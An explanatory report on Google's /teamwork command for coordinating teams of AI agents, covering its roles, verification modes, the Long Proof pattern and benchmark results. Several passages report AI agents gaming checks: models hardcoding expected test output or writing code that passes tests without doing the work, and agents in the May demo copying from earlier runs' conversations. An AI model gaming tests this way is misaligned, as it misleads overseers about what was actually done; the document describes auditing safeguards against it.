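# Google's /teamwork: coordinating teams of AI agents on science and engineering problems

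## What did Google release, and who can use it?

/teamwork is a command in Google Antigravity, Google's software for handing programming and research work to AI agents. A user types the command and describes one large task, such as translating a big program into another programming language or proving a conjecture. A team of agents then splits the task and works on it for hours or days. A result counts as finished only after it passes automatic checks, such as a program's test suite or a proof checker. Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, presented the command on November 13, 2026, in Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, along with results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software and machine-learning engineering.

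Google has offered a preview of the framework since May 2026. In November, it published new results, introduced newer models and made the framework easier to access.

### Agents, harnesses and falsifiers

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The software gives the model a task, and the model outputs a request, such as to open a file or run a command. The software carries out the request and passes the result back, and the loop continues until the task is done or the agent needs input from a person. To repair a failing test, an agent might run the test, read the error message, open the file that caused it, change a line and run the test again. Agents in Antigravity can read and edit files, run terminal commands, search the web and operate a browser, according to *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* by the programmer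 and writer Flavio Copes (2026).

The harness is the software around the model. It controls what each agent sees, does and passes on. A single agent can work with a simple harness, but a team needs a much more elaborate one, because something has to divide the project, assign the parts and track which parts depend on others. In /teamwork, an agent called the orchestrator does this. Each agent gets only the files and tools its part requires, according to Patrick Cornelißen's *Antigravity* (2026), an article on KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals. This restriction should keep agents from losing track of their work in a project that runs for several days.

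Much of a harness consists of written instructions to the models. *Google Antigravity Built an OS (and more)* (Google, 2026) puts the prompts in the first version of /teamwork at "many thousands of lines". Some of these instructions suit only one kind of work, so Google packages them as patterns. A pattern is a reusable plan for one type of task. It sets the agents' roles, their permissions, the stages of the work and the conditions for moving from one stage to the next.

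The choice of model matters even with a good harness. The Antigravity team built its May demonstration, a small operating system, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro could not build it. Any result from /teamwork therefore reflects the specific combination of harness and model used.

Google calls an automatic check that can reject a candidate result a "falsifier". Cornelißen's examples are a test suite, a simulator, the proof checker Lean 4, and the hardware counters that measure how fast a program runs. These checks are used because an agent's own report that it has finished is weak evidence. The Antigravity team noted in May that a language model given too hard a task may write the expected test output into the program, or write code that passes the tests without doing the work.

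Falsifiers vary considerably in strength. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers, so it can show that the program is wrong but can't rule out errors on inputs it didn't try. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, can provide a stronger check because it accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules.

To use Lean, somebody has to rewrite the mathematics in Lean's language, and the rewritten statement and proof are called a formalization. For example, a formal version of Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes could state that for every natural number *n* there is a prime *p* greater than *n*. The usual proof uses the number *n*! + 1, which is the product of all numbers from 1 to *n*, plus 1. This number has a prime factor, which must be larger than *n* because dividing *n*! + 1 by any number from 2 to *n*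 leaves a remainder of 1. Human readers fill in the small steps of this argument without noticing, but Lean rejects the proof unless each step is written out or follows from a theorem in its library.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to read it. If whoever formalized the statement forgot to require that *p* be greater than *n*, Lean would accept a one-line proof that a prime exists, namely 2.

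### From Antigravity to /teamwork

Google announced Antigravity on November 18, 2025, alongside its Gemini 3 Pro model. TechBriefly reported that Antigravity was, at launch, a programming environment where agents could edit code, run commands and test web pages in a browser, and that it also ran models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google offered it as a public preview, free for individuals. Agents documented their work in task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings, which Google calls Artifacts. A person can check these faster than a raw log.

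In this first version, one person could already run several agents at once through a screen that Google described as "mission control". But that person had to coordinate the agents, deciding what each should work on and combining their work afterwards.

On May 19, 2026, Google's Antigravity team moved that job into the software by releasing a command named `/teamwork-preview`. The command was part of Antigravity 2.0, a new desktop app built around conversations with agents. To demonstrate it, the team had agents write the operating system mentioned above from what Google called a single prompt. The system was complete enough to run the video game Doom.

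Within days, outside researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called the "single prompt" claim misleading, because Google's own post goes on to disclose the thousands of lines of prompts behind the demonstration. The post probably means that the user's request was one prompt and the long text was the harness, the standing instructions that give each agent its role. The objection still has merit, because readers of the post cannot tell how much the team tuned those instructions while trying to produce an operating system. In Google's favor, the team released what it described as exactly the same orchestration to subscribers, so others could try it on their own tasks.

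Two weeks later, on June 4, Varun Mohan, the lead of Antigravity (Schneider, 2026), announced on X that the preview was open to every paid plan. He said users had already built projects with teams of more than 100 agents, and warned that the command "can consume lots of tokens" (Mohan, 2026). Tokens are the word fragments that providers count to measure a model's use.

On August 31, Google (2026) published a short post about pairing Antigravity with the model Gemini 3.7 Flash. In it, the company reported several updates to Teamwork and a first batch of research results, including solutions to seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

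The command kept "preview" in its name until the autumn. At the start of September, the menu of *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)*, a page in Google's Antigravity documentation, listed `/teamwork-preview` next to /boost, a leaner command for everyday programming. In mid-October, the Brazilian blogger Renê Fraga still called /teamwork "Teamwork Preview" in *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes* (2026). Cornelißen's article of November 15 mistakenly presents /teamwork and /boost as new commands, although both had existed for months.

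Google has also described the work in different ways. In August it wrote of "autonomous teams of AI agents", while in November Mirrokni wrote that all of the work he was presenting was "done in collaboration with human experts". These descriptions cover partly different results and can both be true, since agents can run for days without help on a problem that a specialist chose, set up and later checked. How much people contributed therefore has to be established separately for each result.

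`/teamwork` can be confused with `/swarm`, a similar command that Google began to preview three days before Mirrokni's post. Both turn one request into a project for several agents. In a swarm, named agents split up the task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work, according to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*. The results Mirrokni presented come from `/teamwork`.

### Plans, models and limits

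Cornelißen reports that people outside Google have been able to run /teamwork with Gemini 4 models since November 13. The two main models are Gemini 4 Argon and the more capable Gemini 4 Carbon. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on October 13, as its executive Koray Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Carbon followed on November 10, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

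Using Carbon in Antigravity requires a Google AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). In November, it was unclear whether cheaper plans would ever get the model (Kanchwala, *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search*). The restriction may matter less than it seems, because Google still recommends Argon for most coding and knowledge work.

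It is less clear which subscription the command requires. In May the Antigravity team limited the preview to Gemini models and to the Ultra plan at $200 a month. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, one user could not work out whether this meant the Australian plan at $345 a month. In June Mohan announced that the preview now covered all paid plans. In November Google did not say which plan was required, and Cornelißen found no mention of /teamwork on Antigravity's price page.

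Mohan's rule from June therefore seems to be the latest explicit one, and nothing indicates that Google has withdrawn it. Most likely, as of early December, any paid plan includes /teamwork and Ultra is necessary only for running it with Carbon. It is unclear whether the free version of Antigravity includes the command. TecStudio's *Google Antigravity chega a 5 milhões de usuários semanais* (2026), published on December 5, reports that Google reset users' Gemini quotas when Antigravity reached five million weekly users. A reset does not change what each plan includes.

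The quota of model use that comes with a paid subscription may be the tighter limit, because a team of agents uses it up quickly. The Antigravity team warned in May that a couple of tasks would exhaust a week's quota on the $200 plan, and that the first task alone might do it. A user whose agents stopped halfway could buy more credits and tell them to resume. That warning was about Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google has given no comparable estimate for the Gemini 4 models. If they use up the quota at a similar rate, a subscriber on a cheaper plan could start a large project with /teamwork but would have to pay extra to finish it.

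Cornelißen reports that 10,000 university researchers can apply for six months of free access to the highest tier. Google also opened Deep Review, which gives feedback on complex documents, with two free runs a week. Companies can get Antigravity through Google Cloud, from $30 per user a month.

The preview ran on the user's computer, which had to stay awake while the team worked. The agents kept to the permissions the user had set for the project. According to Copes's December 1 guide, Antigravity's ordinary agents work similarly: the project files and commands stay on the user's machine, while prompts and the relevant code go to Google's servers for the model to process. Anyone working with an unpublished proof or a company's private code would want to know this before starting a run.

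Users of /teamwork do not yet have everything that Google used. In mid-November, the Rewrite pattern, which Google developed for translating large programs from one programming language to another, was only "soon to be available". Google promised further patterns over the following weeks. At that point, outsiders could give /teamwork a translation job, but they could not repeat Google's largest software projects by the same method.

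### What Google has not disclosed

Google staff wrote nearly all the first-hand accounts of /teamwork. Mirrokni signed the November post, the Antigravity team signed the one from May, and Mohan runs the product. Cornelißen's article is useful on the terms of access, but it is based on two Google pages (Mirrokni's post and the price list), so it cannot independently confirm anything Google reported. According to a note at the end, AI helped to write or edit the article.

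The largest gap is the lack of cost figures. In May the Antigravity team published the full cost of building its operating system, which took 93 agents and 15,314 model calls and came to $916.92 at Google's list prices. Cornelißen notes that Google gave no token counts or costs for the projects in the November post, some of which were far larger. A university group considering applying for one of the free places cannot tell from the announcement what a comparable project would cost after the six months end.

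## How does a /teamwork run get from a request to an accepted result?

A run has two phases. First, the user and a lead agent write down what the team should produce and which checks the result must pass. Then the team works, mostly without the user, until a result passes those checks.

The Chinese technology news site Leiphone published the fullest account of the current procedure, *Google 又把 Agent 玩出新高度* (roughly, "Google takes agents to new heights again"), on December 7, 2026. Google described the preview version in May. The two accounts agree on the order of the work and most of the roles, but only Leiphone's includes the three verification modes and two of the roles.

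### Agreeing on the task

The user starts by talking to one agent. In the preview, the command prompted this main agent to launch the team, according to the forum thread *The /teamwork-preview slash command*. The agent and the user settle the goal, the scope, what the team must deliver and the acceptance conditions, which a result must meet to count as finished. The agent writes this into a task description, and the team starts only after the user confirms it, Leiphone reports.

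The checking agents will compare the work with this document, so it needs to be specific. If a user asks for "a faster program" without saying how much faster, or on which inputs, the team can meet the description and still deliver something useless. Google's Antigravity team said that some software projects will always need close human supervision, partly because their specifications are vague and partly because some problems become obvious only once the work is under way. It recommended agent teams for work that is "challenging (yet well-specified)".

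### The roles

Once the user confirms the description, an agent called the Sentinel hands the project to the Project Orchestrator. The table compares the current roles with those in the preview.

| Role | Job, according to Leiphone | Closest role in Google's May preview |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Hands the project to the Project Orchestrator | Sentinel |
| Project Orchestrator | Sets milestones, works out which parts depend on others, assigns the work | Orchestrator |
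| Explorer | Does research without changing anything | Explorer |
| Worker | Builds the parts | Worker |
| Critic | Checks the reasoning and the implementation | Reviewer |
| Challenger | Looks for counterexamples and failures in unusual cases | Critic |
| Auditor | Checks the record of the work | Auditor |
| Success Auditor | Tests the whole result from end to end | None (the Auditor made the final check) |

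The term "Critic" has apparently changed its meaning since May, when the Critic ran hostile tests on the result and a Reviewer read through the Workers' changes. The Challenger now runs those tests.

All of these agents can run on the same language model, as they did in the May demonstration. A Critic differs from a Worker in its instructions, its files and tools, and what the harness allows it to do. Google built the preview's roles from features that any Antigravity user already had, such as subagents (agents that another agent starts) and background tasks.

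In the preview, the Sentinel started the Orchestrator, watched over the project and told the user when the work was finished. It wrote no code, analyzed no logs and made no technical decisions. The Orchestrator handed out work and combined the reports that came back, but never wrote code or ran a build. This limit probably helps it keep track of the plan, since the details of each repair stay with the agent that makes it.

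A /teamwork run uses three kinds of checking. A Critic reads the work and looks for mistakes. A Challenger tries to make it fail. An Auditor investigates whether the work is genuine, rather than whether it is correct. In the preview, the Auditor inspected the code without running it, looking for signs of cheating such as test answers copied into the program. When the Orchestrator concluded that every milestone was complete, the harness required a final audit before the Sentinel could notify the user.

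Using separate agents for these checks helps because a Critic that has not been through the Worker's long session has to judge the code itself, without the Worker's explanation of why it should work. But if both agents run on the same model, they may still overlook the same error.

### An invented example

The following project is invented, and much simpler than anything that would need a team of agents. It shows how the roles fit together.

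The caretaker of a village hall keeps each day's bookings in a file. She wants a program that lists the times between 9:00 and 18:00 when the hall is empty, so she types /teamwork and describes it in two sentences.

The lead agent asks whether two groups can use the hall at once. They can, so bookings may overlap. The caretaker also supplies the bookings for 20 past days, with the empty times she worked out by hand. The task description now says that the program must match her answers on all 20 days, work for any other list of bookings, and finish within a second. It also says that the agents may not change the 20 test days. She reads the description and confirms it.

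The Sentinel starts a Project Orchestrator, which sets two milestones. One is a reader that turns a file into a list of start and end times. The other is a calculator that uses the list to find the empty times. The calculator depends on the reader because it has to work with the list's format.

An Explorer goes through the 20 files and finds that the caretaker sometimes wrote 9:00 and sometimes 9.00. It recommends that the reader convert every time to minutes after midnight. It also suggests that the calculator take the bookings in order of starting time and keep track of when the hall next becomes empty.

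Now that the format of the list is settled, two Workers can build the parts at the same time. The calculator stores only the time when the current busy period ends. If the next booking starts before then, the calculator replaces the stored time with that booking's end time. For bookings from 10:00 to 12:00 and from 11:00 to 13:00, it correctly finds that the hall is busy from 10:00 to 13:00. The program matches the caretaker's answers on all 20 days.

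A Critic reads the code and notices that the program would crash on a day without bookings, and a Worker fixes this. A Challenger then tries a booking from 10:00 to 14:00 with another inside it, from 11:00 to 12:00. The calculator stores the first booking's end time, 14:00, but replaces it with 12:00 when it processes the second. It then reports that the hall is empty from 12:00, even though the first group has it until 14:00.

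This counterexample is enough to reject the candidate. The 20 test days did not reveal the error because none has one booking entirely inside another. The Orchestrator records the rejection and gives a Worker the code and the failing case. The Worker changes one line so that the calculator keeps the later ending time. The program now passes the new case and the 20 days, and the Challenger cannot make it fail again.

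The Auditor compares the 20 test days with the caretaker's originals. It also searches the program for stored answers, because a Worker could have passed all 20 tests by copying the caretaker's answers into the code, and the other checks might have missed this. Finally, the Success Auditor runs the complete program on the original files, as the caretaker would, and times it. The program meets every condition in the task description, and the Sentinel tells the caretaker it is ready.

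### What a pattern fixes

A mathematical proof needs a different procedure from the village hall project, and so a different pattern. Besides the roles, permissions and stages, a pattern sets where work returns when a stage fails, according to Leiphone. In the example, the rejected calculator went back to a Worker. A pattern could instead send it back to an Explorer for a new plan, which might be wiser after several failed repairs.

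The framework picks a pattern that suits the task, and the Orchestrator then applies it to the project. Because the two are separate, Google can redefine a role without changing how the Orchestrator runs projects.

The conditions for moving between stages can be strict. KIberblick reports that in the Rewrite pattern, for example, agents may start on a module only when its dependencies compile. Mathematical research has its own pattern, Long Proof.

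There are two patterns for general programming. Leiphone reports that Distributed Coding is for engineering work across many files and Iterative Coding is for changes to tightly coupled code, where a change in one place affects which changes are right elsewhere. Judging by their names and intended uses, Distributed Coding divides the work among agents that build in parallel, while Iterative Coding improves the same code in successive rounds.

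Suppose an online shop needs a new search page, a new payment system and automatic emails. Three Workers can build these at the same time if the Orchestrator first settles how the parts will exchange data. That agreement is called an interface, and in the preview the Reviewer's job included checking that each Worker had kept to it.

Speeding up a single calculation is harder to divide among Workers because their changes can conflict. One Worker might rearrange the data in memory while another rewrites the calculation to suit the old arrangement. Each change could work on its own, but the two would fail together. It is safer to make one change, test it and then decide on the next. When Google examined old runs for /boost, it found that alternating between building and revising worked better on tightly coupled code than splitting the job among parallel agents, KIberblick reports.

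### Why the agents pass on files instead of conversations

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's context window fills up as it works, because each new call to the model includes the conversation so far, with all its files, error messages and failed attempts.

This text built up quickly in the May demonstration. Google's team counted over 339 million input tokens for the operating system, and over 2.6 billion tokens including output, the models' internal reasoning and text that the service had cached from earlier calls. The larger total averages about 170,000 tokens for each of the run's 15,314 calls. Much of this was probably text that the model had already processed.

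/teamwork deals with this by keeping the project's state in files in its workspace. Leiphone lists five kinds of information that the agents store there. In the invented example, just after the Challenger's counterexample, the files might contain the following.

| Kind of information | Contents in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal | List the empty times between 9:00 and 18:00, and match all 20 test days |
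| Plan | Build the reader and the calculator, then test them together |
| Progress | Reader finished, calculator rejected |
| Dependencies | The calculator needs the reader's list, with times in minutes |
| Verification record | Passed on 20 of 20 test days, failed on a short booking inside a long one |

A Worker that has never seen the project can repair the calculator from these notes and the code. It does not need the first Worker's conversation, most of which would be a distraction.

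Keeping the state in one place also helps the parts fit together. A newly proved lemma (a smaller result used to prove a theorem) can change the plan for a whole proof, and a change to one module's interface can affect several other modules. Leiphone notes that if each agent produced its own piece and a lead agent joined them at the end, the pieces could easily contradict one another. The Orchestrator can use a record of dependencies to see which parts a change affects.

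Restricting each agent's files and tools is mainly meant to keep it focused, but an incident in May suggests that it can also make a result better evidence of what the agents can do. The first time Google's agents produced a complete operating system, they finished suspiciously quickly. The team discovered that the agents had been consulting conversations from earlier runs, which the team had forgotten to delete. It added safeguards against cheating and repeated the run from scratch.

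#### How a new orchestrator takes over

The Orchestrator has the same problem as everyone else on the team, because reports keep arriving and its context fills up. In the preview, it counted the subagents it had started. When it reached a limit, it went through these steps:

1. It wrote the complete state of the project into handoff files.
2. It stopped its own background tasks.
3. It started a successor with the same goals and permissions.
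4. It shut down, and the successor continued from the files.

Leiphone reports that a new orchestrator can still take over existing work in this way. The method depends on good notes. If the old orchestrator did not record that an approach had failed, its successor might try it again.

Files also help when an agent gets stuck, for instance in an endless loop. In the preview, the agents updated progress files, and a scheduled job regularly checked when these had last changed. If a file had not changed for too long, the Sentinel restarted the agent. Otherwise, one stuck agent could hold up the whole team for hours while the user was asleep.

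### The three verification modes

A team of agents asked to write an operating system could copy one of the many simple ones freely available online. That may be fine for a user who just needs the software, but it would make the project worthless as a test of what the agents can do. According to Leiphone, /teamwork therefore has three verification modes, which differ mainly in how much existing code the agents may reuse.

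- **Development** allows the ordinary reuse of code. Programmers do this all the time, and for most practical work it is the sensible choice.
- **Demo** restricts the use of outside code for the core logic, the part of the program that does the essential work.
- **Benchmark** requires the agents to write their own implementation, and the checks are strict.

In the village hall example, Development mode would let a Worker use an existing library that finds gaps between appointments. In Demo mode, the Workers would probably have to write the calculator themselves but could still use a library to read the files. Benchmark mode would presumably require them to write both parts. Leiphone's one-line descriptions don't specify exactly which parts Workers must write themselves. This matters a great deal in practice, because an operating system, for example, has many parts that one could reasonably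 call core logic.

In every mode, the acceptance rules apply from the start of the project, and Workers must meet them with real work. They may not change the tests in order to pass or submit a stub instead of an implementation. KIberblick's Patrick Cornelißen recommends that people using other tools also prevent agents from editing the tests, which they can do by making the test files read-only.

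Judging a /teamwork result therefore requires knowing which mode the agents used. A program from a Development run may be excellent software but provide little evidence of whether the agents could have written it on their own. Even Benchmark mode can't fully settle that, because the model may have been trained on similar programs. Google's team raised this concern about its own demonstration, since basic operating systems are a common project in computer science courses. In response, it gave the agents a task closer to research, building a small version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. That was a harder test, but AlphaZero is also well known and has a published description.

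### Where a person can step in

The user has the most influence before the team starts. The task description is short enough to read carefully, and a mistake in it is easy to correct at that point. For instance, the caretaker could have added a test day with one booking inside another. The first version of the calculator would then have failed immediately, with no need for a Challenger.

During the run, the user only has to act when the agents need permission. Copes describes how a user works with Antigravity's ordinary agents: they start a task, check on it occasionally and approve the steps that need approval.

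The user can also examine the finished work. In the May demonstration, nobody corrected or guided the agents between the prompt and the finished operating system. Google's team acknowledged that the code was below the standard of experienced developers, and the system lacked many features of modern operating systems, including support for decimal arithmetic in the processor's usual format. A run can succeed despite such shortcomings because the checks can only confirm that a result meets the conditions the user agreed to, which may not cover whether the code is clear or easy to maintain.

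The team also asked whether developers would test their software less once agents did so much of the checking, but did not answer the question. The experts who worked with the agents on the November results may have done much more than confirm a task description and read the final report.

### How /swarm differs

In /teamwork, an Orchestrator assigns tasks and collects reports, and the agents pass their work to each other through the project files. The agents in Google's /swarm command instead coordinate on a shared message board.

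In the village hall example, suppose the Worker building the reader decides to give times in seconds instead of minutes. In a swarm, it could post the change on the board, and the Worker building the calculator could adjust right away. In /teamwork, the change would go into the project's records, and the Orchestrator would pass it on to the agents that need it.

A message board is probably faster when agents often need to share information. But on a large project it could fill up with messages that matter to only a few agents, and every agent that reads the board uses up some of its limited context. /teamwork's approach keeps each agent's reading short, but it relies heavily on the Orchestrator to notice which agents a change affects.

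## How does the Long Proof pattern search for a proof?

In Long Proof, the /teamwork pattern for mathematical research, agents compare several ways of proving a statement before writing any proof. Once one approach is clear enough, they divide it into sections, write the sections separately and then check the whole. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes the research harness that Google turned into this pattern. The harness, called Colosseum for short, can run on any language model.

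### What goes wrong when a model writes a long proof in one pass

A model that starts writing a proof immediately commits to an approach before testing whether it works. If a step on page 30 depends on a false lemma, most of the earlier pages may be useless. Lin and colleagues designed Colosseum to address four difficulties of this kind.

| Difficulty | What can happen in a single pass | How Colosseum deals with it |
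|---|---|---|
| The right strategy is unknown | The model builds on the first plausible idea | Agents compare strategies and attack their weakest claims before anyone writes a proof |
| The proof has several hard steps | Repairing one step changes what another has to prove | The plan records which sections depend on which |
| The proof is very long | The model runs out of space, skips details or changes a definition halfway | Agents write one section at a time, and others then read the assembled proof |
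| Most attempts fail | The next attempt starts from nothing and repeats the mistake | Later agents receive the failed draft, the objections to it and any useful partial results |

Some proofs would be too long for a model to write in a single pass. For a puzzle about cycles posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, Colosseum produced proof drafts of 46 and 75 pages, far more than a model typically writes in one response.

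### From a strategy to a finished proof

The procedure has eight steps. The numbers of agents are the ones that Lin and colleagues used.

1. Many agents each propose a strategy. A proposal has one main route to the proof and at most two backups. It also names the riskiest lemmas and the first serious obstacle. There were 32 proposals per round in the benchmark tests, and sometimes slightly more than 100 on open problems.
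2. Other agents attack the proposals, and the harness merges proposals and objections into a single strategy.
3. An agent called the readiness gate decides whether the strategy is definite enough to divide into sections. If it isn't, the process returns to step 1 with the objections attached.
4. Agents draft 16 plans for the proof, which the harness again merges into one. The plan gives each section a task and lists the earlier sections it may use.
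5. Agents write the sections. Work on a section can start when the sections it depends on are finished, so independent sections proceed in parallel. For a difficult section, 16 agents write competing versions.
6. A reviewer checks each section against its task. If there is a gap, agents try that section again with the failed version and the criticism in front of them. Finished sections elsewhere stay as they are.
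7. The harness assembles the sections, and several agents independently review the complete proof. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject it, however many reviewers were satisfied.
8. If the strategy still looks sound after a rejection, agents revise the affected sections or the outline and return to step 7. If the error undermines the strategy, they go back to step 1.

Lin and colleagues don't give a maximum number of rounds. One run on a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went through 15 rounds of exploration.

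A long search depends on a shared folder of notes, which an agent updates after each round. The notes cover lemmas and the assumptions they need, relevant literature, observations such as patterns in computed examples, and approaches that failed. For each failed approach, the agent records exactly where the argument broke down and under what conditions a variant might still work. Recording only that it failed could lead later agents to dismiss a good idea that needed one more assumption.

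### What the readiness gate lets through

A strategy can pass the gate with its hardest lemma still unproved, because the gate tests whether the remaining uncertainty is confined to particular sections of a stable plan. The four possible verdicts are ready, ready with listed obligations, in need of more exploration, and rejected.

An obligation is something the proof still has to establish. Lin and colleagues call it minor if there is a concrete way to settle it within one section, and major if settling it might change the route, the intermediate goal or the central idea. A strategy with a major obligation goes back to exploration.

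A classical theorem illustrates the difference, although it is far too easy to need Colosseum. Every prime number *p* that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 13 = 2² + 3².

Suppose one agent proposes to build the squares for each prime from the squares for smaller primes, but does not explain how. The gate should send this strategy back, because the missing step is the entire proof and finding it could change the rest of the strategy.

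Another agent proposes three claims:

1. There is a whole number *x* such that *p* divides *x*² + 1.
2. For any whole number *x*, there are whole numbers *a* and *b*, not both zero and both smaller in size than √*p*, such that *p* divides *a* − *xb*.
3. With *x* from the first claim, the numbers *a* and *b* satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *p*.

For *p* = 13, the numbers *x* = 5, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 work, because 13 divides both 5² + 1 = 26 and 2 − 15 = −13. The agent has not yet proved the first two claims in general, but each is precise and has an obvious place in the proof, so this strategy can pass.

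Two agents can now work on the first two claims at the same time, since neither depends on the other. The third section uses both claims. If *p* divides *a* − *xb*, it also divides *a*² − *x*²*b*². It divides *b*²(*x*² + 1) as well, so it divides their sum, *a*² + *b*². Both squares are smaller than *p*, so *a*² + *b*² is more than 0 and less than 2*p*. The only multiple of *p* in that range is *p* itself, so *a*² + *b*² = *p*.

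#### How an error finds its way back to a section

Now suppose the second section proves only that *a* and *b* are at most √*p* in size, rather than smaller than √*p*, and the local reviewers miss the difference. The third section needs the stricter bound to rule out *a*² + *b*² = 2*p*. The second section is true as written, and the third would be correct if the second had proved what it was supposed to.

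Reviewers check the assembled proof to catch errors like this. When an error lies between two sections, they have to name both the section that supplies a result and the section that uses it. Here, the repair takes one sentence in the second section and no change to the first. Because *p* is prime, √*p* is not a whole number, so a whole number that is at most √*p* must be smaller than √*p*.

In a 75-page proof, this saves a lot of work. It also avoids the risk that an agent rewriting everything to fix one inequality will introduce errors into pages that were already correct. Lin and colleagues therefore instruct the revising agents to keep correct material and not to rewrite for style.

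### Merging 32 strategies into one

In Colosseum, agents merge the 32 strategies in small groups over several levels, because a single agent would struggle to compare all the strategies and the objections to them at once.

At the first level, the harness randomly draws 16 groups of five strategies, and the groups can overlap. For each group, an agent reads the five strategies with their objections and writes one new strategy, which another agent criticizes. The 16 new strategies go through the same process to give eight, then five, and finally one. The later stages of the proof start with 16 candidates and continue with eight, five and one.

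If *m* candidates go into *g* groups of *k*, each candidate appears in *gk*/*m* groups on average. With 32 strategies and 16 groups of five, the average is 16 × 5 / 32 = 2.5, so a good idea usually gets more than one chance. But each strategy has a (27/32)¹⁶, or about 7%, chance of being in none of the groups, so on average about two of the 32 are dropped by chance before any merging agent reads them.

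A merging agent can combine parts of different strategies, repair a flaw or keep a less popular route as a backup. The merging agents do not vote, because a vote would favor the most common idea, and several agents may share the same mistake. A merging agent must deal with every serious objection by changing the disputed claim, giving a specific mathematical reason why the objection is wrong, or passing the objection on.

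Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a less common idea may still be lost before it is developed when many candidates are variants of another idea. They suggest grouping strategies by their central idea and merging within each group first, but they have tried this only in preliminary runs.

The search takes many model calls. One round of exploration with 32 starting strategies produces 62 strategies (32 + 16 + 8 + 5 + 1), which takes 124 calls if each strategy is attacked once. By the same count, each later use of the procedure takes 60 calls, so a proof with ten difficult sections would need about 600 calls just to write every section once. Lin and colleagues do not report how many calls their runs made or what they cost.

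### Language models decide when the proof is finished

In the Colosseum paper, a "falsifier" is a language model instructed to look for faults in a candidate, whereas in Google's November announcement it is an automatic check. The model can miss faults, and Lin and colleagues note that a proof may still be wrong even if none are found.

The final verdict also comes from language models, which read the proof as written in ordinary mathematical prose. Colosseum uses formal checks and computer experiments as evidence when they are available, but does not require a Lean proof. An experiment counts as evidence only if the harness has run the program, and a crash counts as missing evidence rather than as a counterexample.

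Colosseum's check on a proof is therefore weaker than Lean's. Anyone assessing a Long Proof result needs to know whether somebody also formalized it or a specialist read it.

### How well it did on TCS-Bench

Google announced in August that its agents had scored 71% on TCS-Bench, a set of 300 proof tasks in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how efficiently. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from papers published between 2020 and 2026 at three leading conferences, FOCS, STOC and SODA.

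Each task removed the proof of one statement from a paper and gave the model the definitions and earlier results it needed, in at most 10,000 tokens. The model had to write a complete proof without internet access. Some tasks were harder because they also left out intermediate lemmas, which the model had to discover and prove itself.

Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap language model, graded each answer four times, with the published proof for comparison. An answer counted as correct if at least three of the four verdicts were favorable.

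| System | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Colosseum | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Colosseum | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Pro (OpenAI) | 68.0% |
| Colosseum, choosing between its two runs | 71.0% |

Colosseum raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 30.3% to 54.0%, but it used far more computation than generating a single answer does. Deep Think, Google's mode for longer reasoning, scored almost as high without Colosseum. A fair test of Colosseum's design would compare it with a simpler method given the same computation, such as having the model write many proofs and pick the best.

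#### Where the 71% comes from

The 71% score comes from choosing between the proofs from the two Colosseum runs. For each task, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight critiques of the proof from the Gemini 3.1 Pro run. If the proof was marked correct in at least five, it became the final answer. Otherwise, the proof from the Gemini 3.7 Flash run did. This method solved 213 tasks, 48 more than the better run alone.

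Google's August post attributes the 71% to pairing Gemini 3.7 Flash with its team of agents and leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.7 Flash alone scored 55.0%.

The choice worked because a second model made it. When Lin and colleagues relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's own verifier instead, the score was 64.7%. Paparas and colleagues found that when Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so the votes gave little indication of which proofs were wrong. This is direct evidence that a reviewer tends to miss the writer's mistakes when both run on the same model, as they did within each of the two runs.

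The exact threshold of five critiques mattered little. With other thresholds, the score stayed between 68.3% and 71.0%.

The two papers disagree on how many tasks at least one of the two runs solved, which is the most that choosing between them could achieve. Paparas and colleagues report 217 tasks, or 72.3%, while Lin and colleagues report 77.3%, which would be 232 tasks. The higher figure seems more likely. The lower figure implies that the critiques picked the correct proof in 103 of the 107 cases where only one run succeeded. The higher figure implies 118 of 137, which is closer to how well the critiques separated good proofs from bad ones overall.

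#### How much the comparison can show

Colosseum led GPT-5.6 Pro by nine tasks out of 300. The grader agreed with human experts on just over 90% of 100 proofs, so it could easily have misjudged more than nine answers. Even that accuracy may be overstated, because Lin and colleagues indicate that it was measured on the same proofs used to tune the grader's instructions. The scores are evidence that Colosseum was about as good as GPT-5.6 Pro, but not that it was better.

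The score for Opus 5 is misleadingly low because the model reached its limit of 128,000 tokens before answering 162 of the tasks. It solved about 98 of the other 138, or 71%, though those 138 may have been easier.

The test was also largely internal to Google. Most of the people who built the benchmark work there, some of them also built Colosseum, and the grader belongs to the same family of models as the two that Colosseum used. The grader has the published proof to compare with, which should make it less likely to miss the same errors as those models. Paparas and colleagues have released the tasks, so others can repeat the test with a different grader.

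Finally, many of the proofs had been online for years, and the models may have seen them in training. This affects every system in the table, so it casts more doubt on the scores than on the differences between them.

### How well it did on programming problems

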